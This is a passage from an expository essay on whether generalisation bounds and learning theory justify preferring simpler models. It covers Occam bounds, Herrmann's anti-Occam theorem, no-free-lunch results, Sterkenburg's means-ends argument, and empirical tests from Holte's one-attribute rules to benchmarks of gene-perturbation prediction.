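Grünwald's *Lucky Ockham* gives a related argument that doesn't assume the data come from a single source. Suppose someone combines the rain forecasts of two forecasters, starting with equal trust in each and updating it by Bayes' rule. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the combined forecast's total loss over any number of days is at most ln 2, about 0.69, more than the better forecaster's. The average extra loss per day therefore goes to zero as the number of days grows. With more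 forecasters, or with less initial trust in the one who turns out best, the limit on the total extra loss is higher, and the daily average can take longer to become negligible.

The same applies to polynomial classifiers. The forum post *Understanding Machine Learning (III)* describes a data source for which a degree-50 polynomial is an excellent predictor. Structural risk minimisation will select a classifier that complex, but only once the sample is very large.

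Some rules in current use have no such adjustment. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) uses a popular program, PySR, to find formulas for how protons move in collisions between heavy atomic nuclei. PySR scores a formula by how much the logarithm of the mean squared error falls for each added unit of complexity, and higher scores are better. Desmond criticises this score as a made-up way of trading accuracy against complexity.

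If each parameter of the spring models counts as one unit, the third, fourth and fifth parameters score 0.095, 0.025 and 0.007, so the three-parameter model is selected. With 10,000 readings and the same average squared residuals, the scores would be the same. But the fifth parameter would then reduce RSS by 70 instead of 0.7, and both AIC and BIC would be lowest for five parameters.

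## What the bounds prove and what they leave open

With 1,000 training cases, the Occam bound limits the true risk of the 20-bit papaya rule to 19.2% and that of the 300-bit rule to 36.5%. These are only upper limits, so they don't prove that the 20-bit rule, which fits the training data worse, will predict better. The 300-bit rule could still have a true risk of 5%.

### Two-sided bounds and the rule that fits worse

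A lower limit on each rule's risk might seem to solve the problem. Replacing δ by δ/2 makes the Occam bound two-sided, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every rule is within its penalty of its training error. If s is the simple rule, c the complex one and ε the penalty, the bounds would prove that the simple rule has lower true risk if

T(s) + ε(s) < T(c) − ε(c)

This can't happen when the simple rule fits worse. T(s) is then already larger than T(c), and the penalties push the two sides further apart. For δ = 0.05, the limits for the two papaya rules are:

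| Training cases | 20-bit rule, 10% training error | 300-bit rule, 4% training error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% to 19.4% | 0% to 36.5% |
| 10,000 | 7.0% to 13.0% | 0% to 14.3% |
| 100,000 | 9.1% to 10.9% | 0.7% to 7.3% |

The ranges overlap until there are about 49,000 cases, after which they separate and the 300-bit rule is better. Two-sided bounds can therefore prove that a complex rule with a better fit has lower true risk than a simple rule with a worse fit, but they can never prove the reverse.

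Tighter bounds would not change this, because the argument uses only the fact that each range contains the rule's training error. The same argument applies to the two-sided bound behind structural risk minimisation, which Sterkenburg states for any sequence of classes. Estimating the difference between the two risks directly does not help either, because the 300-bit rule did 6 points better in training, and any range around that figure includes values that favour it.

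Choosing the rule with the lower limit is still sensible for someone who wants the best available guarantee. Ranking the rules by their true risks takes more information, such as results on held-out data. Suppose both papaya rules predict 1,000 new cases. On 150 of these, exactly one rule is wrong, and in 95 of the 150 it is the 300-bit rule. If the true risks were equal, each of the 150 errors would be equally likely to come from either rule, and the chance of the 300-bit rule making 95 or more of them would be less than 1 in 1,000. That would be strong evidence that the 20-bit rule predicts better.

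The alternative is to assume something about the source of the data. Cp can rank a worse-fitting curve higher because it adds to the training error the expected gap between training error and prediction error, rather than an upper limit on that gap. Calculating the expected gap requires the noise variance.

The 95% probability also applies to the draw of the data, before anyone has seen it. Once the data are in and the fitting method has picked a rule, the theorem doesn't imply that this rule's risk is within its limit with 95% probability. Sterkenburg describes two ways of applying the guarantee to the chosen rule. One follows the statistician Ronald Fisher in reasoning that either the training error is close to the true risk or something exceptional has happened, and that it is reasonable to dismiss the exceptional case. The other follows Jerzy Neyman and treats the limit as a policy. Someone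 who always acts on such limits will be wrong in at most 5% of cases in the long run.

### Few rules or simple rules

In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) accepts the bound but rejects the usual conclusion that it justifies preferring simple rules. There are few short strings of 0s and 1s, so anyone who considers only rules with short descriptions searches a small set. Shalizi argues that the guarantee comes entirely from the set's small size, and that an equally small set of very complicated rules would do just as well.

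In his example, Shalizi numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of training cases. For m = 7 the number is 7 to the power 823,543, which takes about 2.3 million bits to write out, and for m = 11 it takes about a trillion bits. Most of these rules must therefore be very long programs. But with 1,000 cases there are only 168 of them, so if one gets every case right, the union bound limits its true risk to about 0.8%, the same limit as for 168 short rules. He adds that a random selection of rules would also work if it were sparse enough.

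One reply is that any rule in a small set can be described briefly by its position on a list. Anyone who has the list of 168 rules needs only 8 bits to pick one out, and with this code the Occam bound for a rule with no training errors is again about 0.8%. Shalizi's rules don't need a special list, because m^(m^m) takes only a few symbols in any language that has exponents.

Under this reply, the theorem's wording is correct, since every small set corresponds to some short code. But Shalizi's point also holds, because a rule with a short codeword doesn't have to be simple in any ordinary sense. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had reached the same conclusion in 1978. According to Sterkenburg, Pearl derived guarantees for sets of simple hypotheses and then remarked that any other set of the same size would have given identical results.

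A code can favour complicated rules only up to a point, however. The shares of the failure probability can't add up to more than δ, so at most 2^L rules can have codewords of L bits. For any given length, all but finitely many rules on an infinite list must therefore have longer codewords. Sterkenburg makes the same point about structural risk minimisation, where the weights over an infinite sequence of classes must shrink towards zero, so classes far along the sequence eventually have prohibitive penalties. Any such scheme must therefore favour some rules over others, but the mathematics doesn't determine which ones.

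### Herrmann's anti-Occam theorem

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann supported this kind of objection with a theorem. Blumer and colleagues had proved in 1987 that a method which quickly finds fairly short rules matching all the data is a successful learner in Valiant's sense, known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), Herrmann proved a very similar result that, if read as the 1987 theorem is read to justify Occam's razor, would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor", a preference for more complex hypotheses. His method considers only the most complex hypotheses, as many of them as the 1987 method considers simple ones, and it needs no more data. Since both theorems are true, he concluded that neither justifies preferring simpler or more complex hypotheses.

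In a 2018 conference abstract, Herrmann argued that for learning to be possible, the set of candidates must not grow too fast and must be certain to contain a hypothesis close to the true one. He calls the condition behind this a similarity property and regards it as the unstated assumption that learning mostly depends on.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, give two answers. The first is that "the most complex hypotheses" may not exist. Adding lines that do nothing makes any program longer, so a hypothesis can have infinitely many descriptions, none of them the longest. Counting only the shortest description of each hypothesis would avoid this, but finding that description is NP-hard for some classes.

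Their other answer concerns the similarity property. An Occam algorithm may return a rule of up to ℓ^c × m^α bits, where ℓ is the length of the true rule, c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1. This limit is never smaller than ℓ, so the true rule is always among the candidates and no assumption about similar hypotheses is needed. In practice, a learner can start with the shortest rules and raise the limit until one fits, because length has a minimum of zero.

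A list of 168 arbitrary long rules offers no such assurance. Keinath-Esmail and Louis illustrate this with a true rule whose number on the list of all rules comes from a formula involving Ramanujan primes, a subset of the primes. Someone who knew this could learn efficiently by searching only the few rules with such numbers, but anyone else would have no reason to look there.

In a note added to his page in 2025, Shalizi says it is unfair to call Herrmann's algorithms ill-defined. He thinks they are well defined but depend on how the hypotheses are written down, just as the original Occam algorithms do.

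The disagreement is narrow, because Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They quote Pearl's statement that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility", and they suspect that the 1987 paper's remarks about Occam's razor were "decorative prose". They still defend the practical value of searching by length when little is known about the target, and this defence seems right under its assumptions of noiseless labels and a true rule much shorter than the data.

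### The choice of language

Because description length depends on the language, two people can reach different limits for the same predictions. The single papaya rectangle takes 20 bits on a chart of softness against colour. Suppose another newcomer records the sum and difference of softness and colour instead. The same region is then a tilted rectangle, and a code for upright rectangles can only approximate it with many small ones. Fifteen of them take 300 bits to describe. If the training error stays at 10%, the limit with 1,000 cases rises from 19.2% to 42.5%, although the predictions have hardly changed. Both limits are valid, but the second is much less informative.

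The choice among general-purpose programming languages matters less in principle, because a translator lets a program written in one run in another. The description lengths in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. But a 1,000-bit translator alone would account for a penalty of 59 percentage points with 1,000 cases and still 1.9 points with a million.

VC dimension doesn't depend on the coordinate system. The class of upright rectangles keeps its VC dimension of 4 even if redrawing the chart tilts them all. Sterkenburg argues that no definition of simplicity for individual hypotheses can be equally robust, since a new coordinate system can turn a straight line into a wiggly curve. But someone still has to choose the class, and that choice can depend on the coordinates.

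### The subfamily problem

Forster and Sober raised a related difficulty about AIC in 1994. Suppose the student with ten spring readings draws the degree-9 polynomial through all of them and then declares this one curve to be a family of its own. With only one member, the family has no adjustable parameters, and its RSS is zero, so Cp and AIC give it a score of 0. The straight line, with two parameters, scores 12 on average when σ² is 1. The penalty for complexity seems to have vanished, and the wiggliest curve now gets the better score.

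Structural risk minimisation has the same problem. Anyone who has seen the data can define a sequence of classes whose first member contains only the rule that fits perfectly, and the method will select that rule.

Families, like codes, must be chosen before anyone sees the data. The student's curve has not changed, so its expected error on fresh readings is still 2σ², not the σ² that a perfect family without parameters would have. As Sterkenburg argues in terms of probabilities, nothing guaranteed before sampling that this particular curve would fit, so no guarantee can justify choosing it afterwards.

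He also concludes that the theory can't support a blanket instruction such as "for equal fit, always prefer linear to quadratic", because advice based on these guarantees depends on the classes someone has chosen. A different division of the polynomials, fixed in advance, would have equally valid guarantees, though dividing them by degree seems natural and may often work well.

### Simple and complex worlds

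In *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022) analysed what happens when the chosen order doesn't suit the problem. They used two families of models, a simple one and a complex one with a larger VC dimension, neither of which contains the other. The data come from a member of one family, with a little noise added, and the question is how many cases are enough to guarantee that the fitting method selects a model from the correct family.

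Suppose the best models of a simple and a complex family differ in true risk by Δ. Choosing the model with the lowest training error is safe if the two families' penalties add up to less than Δ, because chance can't then reverse the order. Structural risk minimisation adds each family's penalty to its training error, which favours the simple family by the difference between the penalties. If the simple family contains the better model, the choice is safe when twice the smaller penalty is below Δ. If the complex family contains it, twice the larger penalty must be below Δ.

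For example, take VC dimensions of 3 and 10, a loss between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.2 and δ = 0.05. Their formulas then give these sufficient sample sizes:

| Correct family | Lowest training error | Structural risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5,600 | 3,100 |
| Complex | 5,600 | 9,000 |

Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues conclude that a preference for simplicity can speed up or slow down learning, depending on the world. With enough data, both methods find the correct family, whichever it is.

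Sterkenburg accepts that the guarantees depend on how well the classes match the problem, but thinks the claim that the penalty "provably slows down" learning may go too far. The figures are sample sizes guaranteed to be enough, not the minimum needed. When the truth is complex, structural risk minimisation might need far fewer than 9,000 cases. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds give only sufficient sample sizes, but expect necessary sample sizes to show the same pattern.

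The bounds also measure success by how soon a method finds the correct family, but with ten readings from the bent spring, the false straight line predicts better than the true quadratic. A penalty can delay finding a complex true family and still improve predictions in the meantime.

### Norton's background facts

The philosopher John Norton goes further and argues that appeals to simplicity always stand in for facts about the subject, and that good inference depends on these facts and not on any universal rule. As Sterkenburg summarises it, Norton finds that ordinary curve fitting relies on three conditions: there is a suitable model of the errors, the way of writing the curves suits the processes at work, and the families of curves are ordered so that stronger or more probable processes come first.

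The spring is a good example of this. Someone who starts with a straight line and then adds a bend relies on knowing that a spring's extension is nearly proportional to the load. Someone fitting a record of tides would start with sine waves that have the periods of the Moon's and Sun's apparent motions, rather than a line. In both cases the simplest family is a good starting point because of what people know about springs and tides.

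If Norton is right, Occam's razor amounts to the claim that the subject is simple in the chosen language, and a justification that relies on the razor would be circular.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which go back to work by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s, give a mathematical reason to think that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose an island has only five kinds of papaya, and all papayas of one kind taste the same. A newcomer has tried three kinds. The other two kinds can be tasty or not in four combinations, all compatible with everything the newcomer has tasted. One method predicts that both are tasty, and another that only kind 5 is:

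| Truth about kinds 4 and 5 | Errors of "both tasty" | Errors of "only 5 tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Only 4 tasty | 1 | 2 |
| Only 5 tasty | 1 | 0 |
| Neither tasty | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Every method is right half the time on inputs outside the training data when its accuracy is averaged over all possible truths. This holds for any number of kinds of input, whether the method prefers simple or complicated rules.

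Domingos used this result to argue against the idea that simplicity generally improves accuracy. For every domain in which the simpler of two models is more accurate, there is another in which the more complex model is more accurate.

The theorem shows that a method can be better than guessing only if its preferences match the problem. It doesn't show that all methods do equally well on real problems, because it gives equal weight to every possible truth. That is like assuming that a coin toss decides the taste of each kind of papaya. Tasting some kinds would then reveal nothing about the others, so no method could predict their taste better than guessing.

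The proof of the fundamental theorem shows the same thing without averaging, by constructing, for any given method, a source on which that method probably does badly. Structural risk minimisation can't avoid this by using more and more classes, because when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no sequence of classes that each have finite VC dimension can cover every possible hypothesis.

### Sterkenburg's argument from means and ends

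Sterkenburg concedes that nothing can justify one class of hypotheses for every problem. But he distinguishes between a method with a built-in class and the recipe of choosing the rule with the lowest training error from whatever class the user supplies. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to each method with a built-in class. The guarantee for the recipe compares the chosen rule only with the best rule in the supplied class. That best rule may still predict badly, and the user is responsible for that because the user supplied the class.

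His earlier paper turns this into an argument for simplicity:

1. Only a class with finite VC dimension guarantees that training errors will be close to true risks and that the selected rule will be nearly the best in the class. The smaller the VC dimension, the stronger the guarantees.
2. People who learn from data should aim for these guarantees.
3. They should therefore choose a simple class, as far as their knowledge of the problem allows.

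He calls this a means-ends argument, because a simple class is the means to an end that he thinks people should have. The argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple. The qualification about knowledge is essential, because the simplest class contains a single hypothesis and leaves nothing to learn. Users have to choose a class wide enough that they can expect it to contain a good rule.

That qualification is also the argument's weak point. People often know so little that they would need a very wide class of hypotheses, whose guarantee would be useless. The 2026 paper therefore extends the argument to complex classes, with a weaker guarantee. The user divides the complex class into a sequence of simpler ones and applies structural risk minimisation. Given enough data, this method will with high probability predict nearly as well as any given hypothesis in the class. The amount of data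 needed depends on the hypothesis but not on the source of the data. Sterkenburg argues that getting this guarantee requires trading fit for simplicity.

In support, he proves that choosing the rule with the lowest training error never achieves this when the VC dimension is infinite. The proof takes any hypothesis h in the class and a set of 2m points that the class shatters. The source draws its cases from these points and labels each case as h does with probability 2/3, so the true risk of h is 1/3. In a large sample of m cases, many points appear only once, and some of those have a wrong label. Because the class allows every labelling, the rule with the lowest training error fits these wrong labels. Sterkenburg shows that, with probability more than 1/45, its true risk is at least 1/48 above that of h. These figures are small, but they don't shrink as m grows, since there is a new set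 of points for every m.

This rules out only one rival. Sterkenburg acknowledges that he has no proof that every method with similar guarantees must trade fit for simplicity, and he names cross-validation as a possible exception.

### Luckiness

The guarantee in the extended argument depends on how well the chosen sequence of classes suits the problem. Sterkenburg argues that it is still worth having, using an idea that Grünwald and others call luckiness. The user gains a lot if a class early in the sequence contains a good rule, and loses little otherwise.

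He illustrates this with papaya-style charts of two measurements. The user can either treat all quadratic boundaries as one class or divide them into a class of straight boundaries and the full quadratic class, with equal weights. Up to a constant factor, the penalty is √((d + ln k + ln(1/δ))/m), where d is the VC dimension and k is the number of classes.

Sterkenburg gives the VC dimensions as 4 and 5, which doesn't agree with the standard results. Straight boundaries in the plane have VC dimension 3, as the argument with three and four points showed. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues, citing Vapnik's textbook, note that the VC dimension of a linear model equals its number of parameters, and that a polynomial becomes a linear model when its powers count as extra inputs. A general quadratic boundary has six coefficients, so its VC dimension is 6. (If only parabolas that open upwards or downwards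 count, it is 4.) The correction matters for the argument. With δ = 0.05, dividing the class changes the penalty as follows:

| VC dimensions | Best rule has a straight boundary | Best rule needs a curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 2% lower | 4% higher |
| 3 and 6 | 14% lower | 4% higher |

With Sterkenburg's figures, the possible loss is larger than the possible gain, which is the opposite of luckiness. The example would support his argument if the figures were 3 and 6.

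His larger example is more convincing. It has 100 classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. The comparison is with the penalty for treating the largest class as a whole:

| Earliest class that contains the best rule | Change in the penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% lower |
| 25 | 44% lower |
| 50 | 25% lower |
| 75 | 10% lower |
| 100 | 2% higher |

The penalty is lower for 95 of the 100 classes. Not knowing the right class adds a term of ln 100, or about 4.6, which is small compared with a VC dimension of 100.

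### Knowing when to start again

Luckiness is little comfort to an unlucky user, however. If the penalty for the whole class was too large to be useful, a penalty that is 2% larger is no better. Sterkenburg therefore adds an argument about what the user can learn from the result. There are three possibilities:

- **A low training error in an early class.** The penalty is small, so the user has reason to think that the true risk is also low and can go ahead.
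- **A high training error in an early class.** The penalty is again small, so the true risk is probably high too. If a 20-bit rule gets 40% of 10,000 cases wrong, for instance, its true risk is probably between 37% and 43%. The user should go back and think about the problem again.
- **A rule from a late class.** The guarantee is weak, but the method would rarely go so far if an early class were good. This suggests that the sequence doesn't suit the problem, and the user should again reconsider.

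Sterkenburg's reply to Norton follows from this. A sequence that matches the facts gives better guarantees, so background knowledge still matters. But the user doesn't have to believe that it does match them, because a poor match will probably become apparent. He quotes Grünwald's remark that "a strategy cannot be true or false", only clever or stupid. Starting with simple models when there is little data can be clever even if the truth is complex.

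This is a good defence of the procedure, but someone who starts again with the same data chooses the new classes after seeing it, so the guarantee no longer covers those classes, just as in the subfamily problem. Reliable bounds for the second attempt require new data. The advice about late classes also needs care when the sample is large, since structural risk minimisation may rightly choose a complex class once there is enough data to support it.

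Sterkenburg limits his claims to prediction from a stable source. He leaves open whether the argument applies to large neural networks. The section "When a model fits the noise and still predicts well" discusses that question.

### Kelly's route to the truth

The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends simplicity without any bound on prediction error. He thinks Occam's razor should help people find the true theory, whereas minimising risk only serves passive prediction. Sterkenburg reports Kelly's objection that people act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the source of the data. For example, if a hospital treats the patients its rule picks out, fewer of them will have heart attacks, and the rule's earlier true risk no longer applies. Kelly also objects that the argument from overfitting depends on noise. Sterkenburg accepts these points as limits on the scope of statistical learning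 theory.

Kelly's own argument is that people who keep to the simplest theory compatible with the evidence take the most direct path to the truth. Suppose two students want to know whether the spring's law is straight or bent, and a small bend becomes noticeable only after many readings. One student answers "straight" until the readings show a bend. This student never changes the answer if the law is straight, and changes it once if the law is bent.

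The other student answers "bent" from the start, without evidence. If the readings keep showing no bend, this student must eventually switch to "straight", or they would never reach the truth if the spring is straight. But later readings may still show a very small bend and force a switch back. This student then changes answers twice, while the student who began with "straight" changes once.

In his notes on *Occam's razor*, Shalizi recommends Kelly's work and considers its justification almost the only one that neither begs the question nor makes massive assumptions about the world. He points out that hoping for a simple truth seems to contradict experience. He is not fully convinced by the definitions of "complexity" and "faster" in the theorems so far, though he expects that this can be fixed. The argument also gives no indication of how close anyone is to the truth after a given number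 of readings, whereas a generalisation bound is designed to limit that distance.

With ten readings from the bent spring, Kelly's argument and the calculation of prediction error both usually lead the student to the straight line. If the student already knows that the law bends, Kelly's argument, like Jeffreys's, gives no reason to choose the line, but the calculation still does.

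## How simpler models have fared on real data

Generalisation bounds can't prove that the model with the worse fit predicts better, but testing both models on cases not used to train either one can give strong evidence of it. Kearns and colleagues ran such tests on an invented problem with a known answer. With real data, nobody knows the true rule or the exact amount of noise, so it is harder to tell why one model predicted better.

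### One attribute against a decision tree

In the early 1990s, machine-learning researchers often tested their methods on a collection of datasets at the University of California at Irvine (UCI). In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, Holte (1993) measured how accurately a rule could classify such data using only one attribute, such as a mushroom's odour.

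Robert Holte's program, 1R, builds one rule for each attribute. For every value of the attribute, the rule predicts the most common class among the training cases with that value. 1R divides numerical attributes into intervals and normally requires more than six cases of the same class in each, because very narrow intervals would fit noise. It then selects the rule with the lowest training error.

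Holte compared the simpler program with C4, which builds a decision tree from as many attributes as are useful and then prunes branches that have little support in the data. He trained both programs on two-thirds of each dataset, tested them on the rest and averaged the results over 25 random splits.

The tree was more accurate on all 16 datasets, by 5.7 percentage points on average. On half of them the difference was at most 2.6 points. These six show the range:

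| Dataset | Cases | Always guess the most common class | One attribute | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 51.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 54.5% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
| Breast cancer | 286 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Soybean diseases | 47 | 36.2% | 81.0% | 97.5% |
| Chess endgames | 3,196 | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% |

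The one-attribute rules did well where a single attribute carried most of the information, as in the dataset of votes in Congress. When Holte deleted the best attribute from that dataset, the one-attribute rule's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 86.8% and the tree's from 95.6% to 89.4%. The trees were also less complex in use than they looked, since their longest branches had 6.6 tests on average but classifying a typical case took only 2.3.

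In the chess data, 35 of the 36 attributes have just two values, so a one-attribute rule can do little more than sort the positions into two groups. In the breast cancer data, the attributes are weak predictors of the outcome. Few methods of any kind had beaten always guessing the most common class by more than two percentage points, and the one-attribute rule did worse than that baseline.

Holte's results show that simplicity often costs little accuracy. They don't show that it improves accuracy, since the simpler rule never won.

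### Larger trees with the same training error

Holte's rules and trees differed in both training error and complexity. To isolate the effect of complexity, Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, compared pairs of trees that gave the same answer on every training case. He accepted that no method can be best on all conceivable problems, but argued that people don't choose their problems at random, because they pick inputs they expect to be related to the outcome. He wanted to know whether the simpler tree of a pair usually predicts better on such problems.

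Papayas can illustrate his method for enlarging a tree. Suppose the newcomer has tasted three soft, pale papayas, all tasty, and seven hard ones, none tasty. Five of the hard ones were dark. A standard tree can separate the tasty papayas from the rest by softness alone, so it predicts "tasty" for soft, dark papayas too, although the newcomer has never tried one.

Webb's program searches for such empty regions and compares the evidence from different attributes. If P of the T cases in a group have a given label, it rates the evidence for that label as (P + 1)/(T + 2). The three soft papayas give "tasty" a rating of 4/5 and the five dark ones give "not tasty" 6/7, so the program adds a branch that predicts "not tasty" for soft, dark papayas. The tree is now larger but gives the same answers for the ten tasted papayas.

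Webb applied this to trees from C4.5, a later version of C4, on 13 UCI datasets. He split each dataset 100 times, with 80% of the cases for training and 20% for testing. The additional branches made most trees about 50% larger. Mean accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 datasets for both pruned and unpruned trees. Of the 26 comparisons, 15 had a statistically significant gain and two had a significant loss.

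The 100 splits reuse the same cases, so the significance tests overstate the evidence. Three of the datasets also share the same cases and differ only in the outcome to predict. Still, gains on 12 of 13 datasets are hard to attribute to chance. The gains were small, at most 1.6 points on any dataset.

Webb's tables also bear on a different question, which is whether to accept a worse fit for a simpler tree. Pruning does exactly that. Averaged over the 13 datasets, his results are:

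| Tree | Nodes | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 55 | 84.9% |
| Unpruned, with added branches | 84 | 85.6% |
| Pruned | 33 | 85.8% |
| Pruned, with added branches | 51 | 86.2% |

Pruning raised accuracy on nine datasets, lowered it on one and made no visible difference on three. Both removing and adding branches helped, probably because the two changes affect different kinds of branches. Pruning removes branches that rest on a few cases and may fit noise. The branches Webb added don't fit any training case more closely, and they rely on groups of cases with stronger evidence than the original leaf had. His method also assumes that similar cases tend to belong to the same class, which seems to be true of these datasets.

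In *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper* (2007), Esmeir and Markovitch sampled decision trees consistent with training data from many real-world domains, and reported convincing evidence that the simpler trees are preferable. This is compatible with Webb's result, because larger trees may be worse on the whole even if someone can construct particular ones that are better.

Webb thought that a simple hypothesis is generally "easier to understand, communicate and employ", and that this is a good enough reason to prefer one.

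### The complexity of the winner or the number of candidates

According to *An Experimental Test of Occam's Razor in Classification* (Zahálka and Zelezný, 2011), Domingos proposed in 1999 that complex models tend to overfit only because they usually come from fitting methods that try more models. A simple model chosen from a very long list would then be more likely to overfit than a complex model chosen from a short one.

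Holte's data show that simplicity alone is not much protection. He also ran 1R on each whole dataset and measured its accuracy on the same cases:

| Dataset | Cases | Accuracy on its own training data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour contracts | 57 | 84.2% | 71.5% |
| Hepatitis | 155 | 84.5% | 76.3% |
| Breast cancer | 286 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.5% | 98.4% |

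On the 57 cases in the labour data, even a rule with only one attribute looked almost 13 points better than it was. Part of the difference arises because the rules in the last column were trained on only two-thirds of the cases. Most of it probably comes from selection, since 1R chooses among 16 attributes and, for numerical ones, among many possible intervals. With thousands of cases, the effect disappears.

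*Beyond Occam's Razor*, a talk by Domingos published in 2000, describes how to estimate a model's expected error from the steps of the search that found it. Two versions of this method significantly improved the accuracy of a program that learns rules. Domingos acknowledged that the method's conclusion seems paradoxical, because the same hypothesis gets a different expected error depending on the search that found it.

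The paradox goes away because the way a hypothesis was found affects the evidence about it, not its true risk. As with the coin-flipping rules, a good score is weaker evidence of low risk when it is the best of many.

Zahálka and Zelezný tested Domingos's hypothesis with polynomial classifiers on 30 UCI datasets, and the results supported it at the 5% significance level. They warn that it is difficult to separate a model's complexity from the number of candidates considered. Raising the degree of a polynomial, for example, makes the curve more complex and also gives the fitting method more curves to choose from. Domingos's view agrees with Shalizi's point that a generalisation bound is tighter for a small set of candidates, whether or not they are simple.

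### Predicting the effects of gene perturbations

The most closely studied recent comparison comes from biology. Cells make RNA from their genes, and the amount of RNA from a gene is called its expression. Biologists can use CRISPR tools to turn a chosen gene up or down, called a perturbation, and measure how the expression of other genes changes. There are about 200 million pairs of human genes, too many to test, so a model that predicts the effects of perturbing them would be very useful.

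Several groups have built large neural networks to predict the effects of gene perturbations. Some are foundation models, which learn general patterns from millions of cells and are then adjusted for a particular task. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other neural networks against much simpler methods.

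Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues first used data from a line of cancer cells in which 100 genes were turned up individually and 124 pairs of genes were turned up together. They trained the models on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then had them predict the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs, and measured the distance between predicted and observed expression over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes.

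One of the simple methods adds the two separate effects on the logarithm of a gene's expression. If that logarithm is 2.0 in untreated cells, 2.5 after perturbing A and 2.3 after perturbing B, the method predicts 2.5 + 2.3 − 2.0 = 2.8 for both together. It uses no data on pairs, but all seven neural networks had substantially larger errors.

The additive rule did well because it is nearly right in this domain. Only 5,035 of the 124,000 combinations of a perturbation pair and a measured gene, or about 4%, departed from the sum by clearly more than noise would explain. A more flexible model could do better on those combinations, but none of the networks identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. The networks also had only 62 training pairs from which to learn how effects combine. They did not seem to be fitting noise, since for most genes the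 predictions of three of them did not vary with the perturbation, and those of two others varied much less than the real effects.

The other test was harder, because the models had to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that was not perturbed in the training data. It used three further datasets. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared the networks with two simple methods:

- **The mean.** This predicts the average expression across the training perturbations, whatever gene is perturbed.
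- **A linear model.** This describes each measured gene and each perturbation by ten numbers, which it derives from the training data, and fits a 10 × 10 table of weights to connect them.

No neural network consistently beat either of these, probably for the same reason that a straight line was the better choice for ten readings from the bent spring. A model can beat the average only if it estimates each perturbation's specific effect accurately enough, which is hard with limited data.

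Further tests suggested that the main limitation was the kind of data. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave the linear model the gene descriptions that two foundation models had learned, it beat the mean but did not consistently beat the ordinary linear model. The model that consistently performed best was a linear model whose descriptions of the perturbations came from separate perturbation experiments, which used a different cell line for two of the three datasets. Data on actual perturbations helped much more than data on millions of unperturbed cells.

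Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and limited the fine-tuning of each network to three days. They asked the networks' developers to review the study's code, to reduce the risk of misusing the models. The developers of one network, CPA, sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the published figures come from the original code.

Wong, Hill and Moccia at Pfizer also found that a simple baseline outperformed leading deep-learning models (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, 2025). *Systema*, published the same year, found that simple averages performed about as well as three established networks on ten datasets from five cell lines.

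### The choice of score and of rival

These findings seem to contradict earlier ones, such as those in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023). There, GEARS, one of the networks that later failed to beat the mean, outperformed three other methods on data from 1,543 and 1,092 perturbations, but none of the three predicted the mean. One assumed no change, one spread the effect of a perturbation along an estimated network of genes, and the third, CPA, was not designed for unseen genes. A claim that a complex model beats simple ones therefore depends on which simple ones the researchers tried.

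The score matters too. *PerturBench* (2024) objected that several benchmarks, including an early version of the one by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, used only mean squared error. A small calculation shows why this could be a problem. Suppose the true effects on a gene have variance 1 across perturbations, and a model predicts each effect with an independent error of variance 1.5. Its mean squared error is 1.5, while always predicting the average gives 1.0. But the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.63 with the true effects, so they would help a biologist pick out the strongest perturbations, and the average can't do this at all. (Shrinking the model's predictions to 40% of their distance from the average would also bring its squared error down to 0.6.)

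The published version of the benchmark also scored the correlation between predicted and observed changes from untreated cells, and the overall result was the same. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because perturbed cells tend to differ from untreated ones in ways that many perturbations share, which *Systema* calls systematic variation. A method that predicts only these shared changes can get a good correlation without predicting any effect specific to perturbing a particular gene.

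Deciding which genes to include in the score is also difficult. In a November 2025 talk, Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber pointed out that noise can dominate a score based on all genes, while a score based only on the genes that changed most leaves out those that should have stayed the same. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that foundation models do better on some scores in several newer benchmarks, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the score to suit the intended use.

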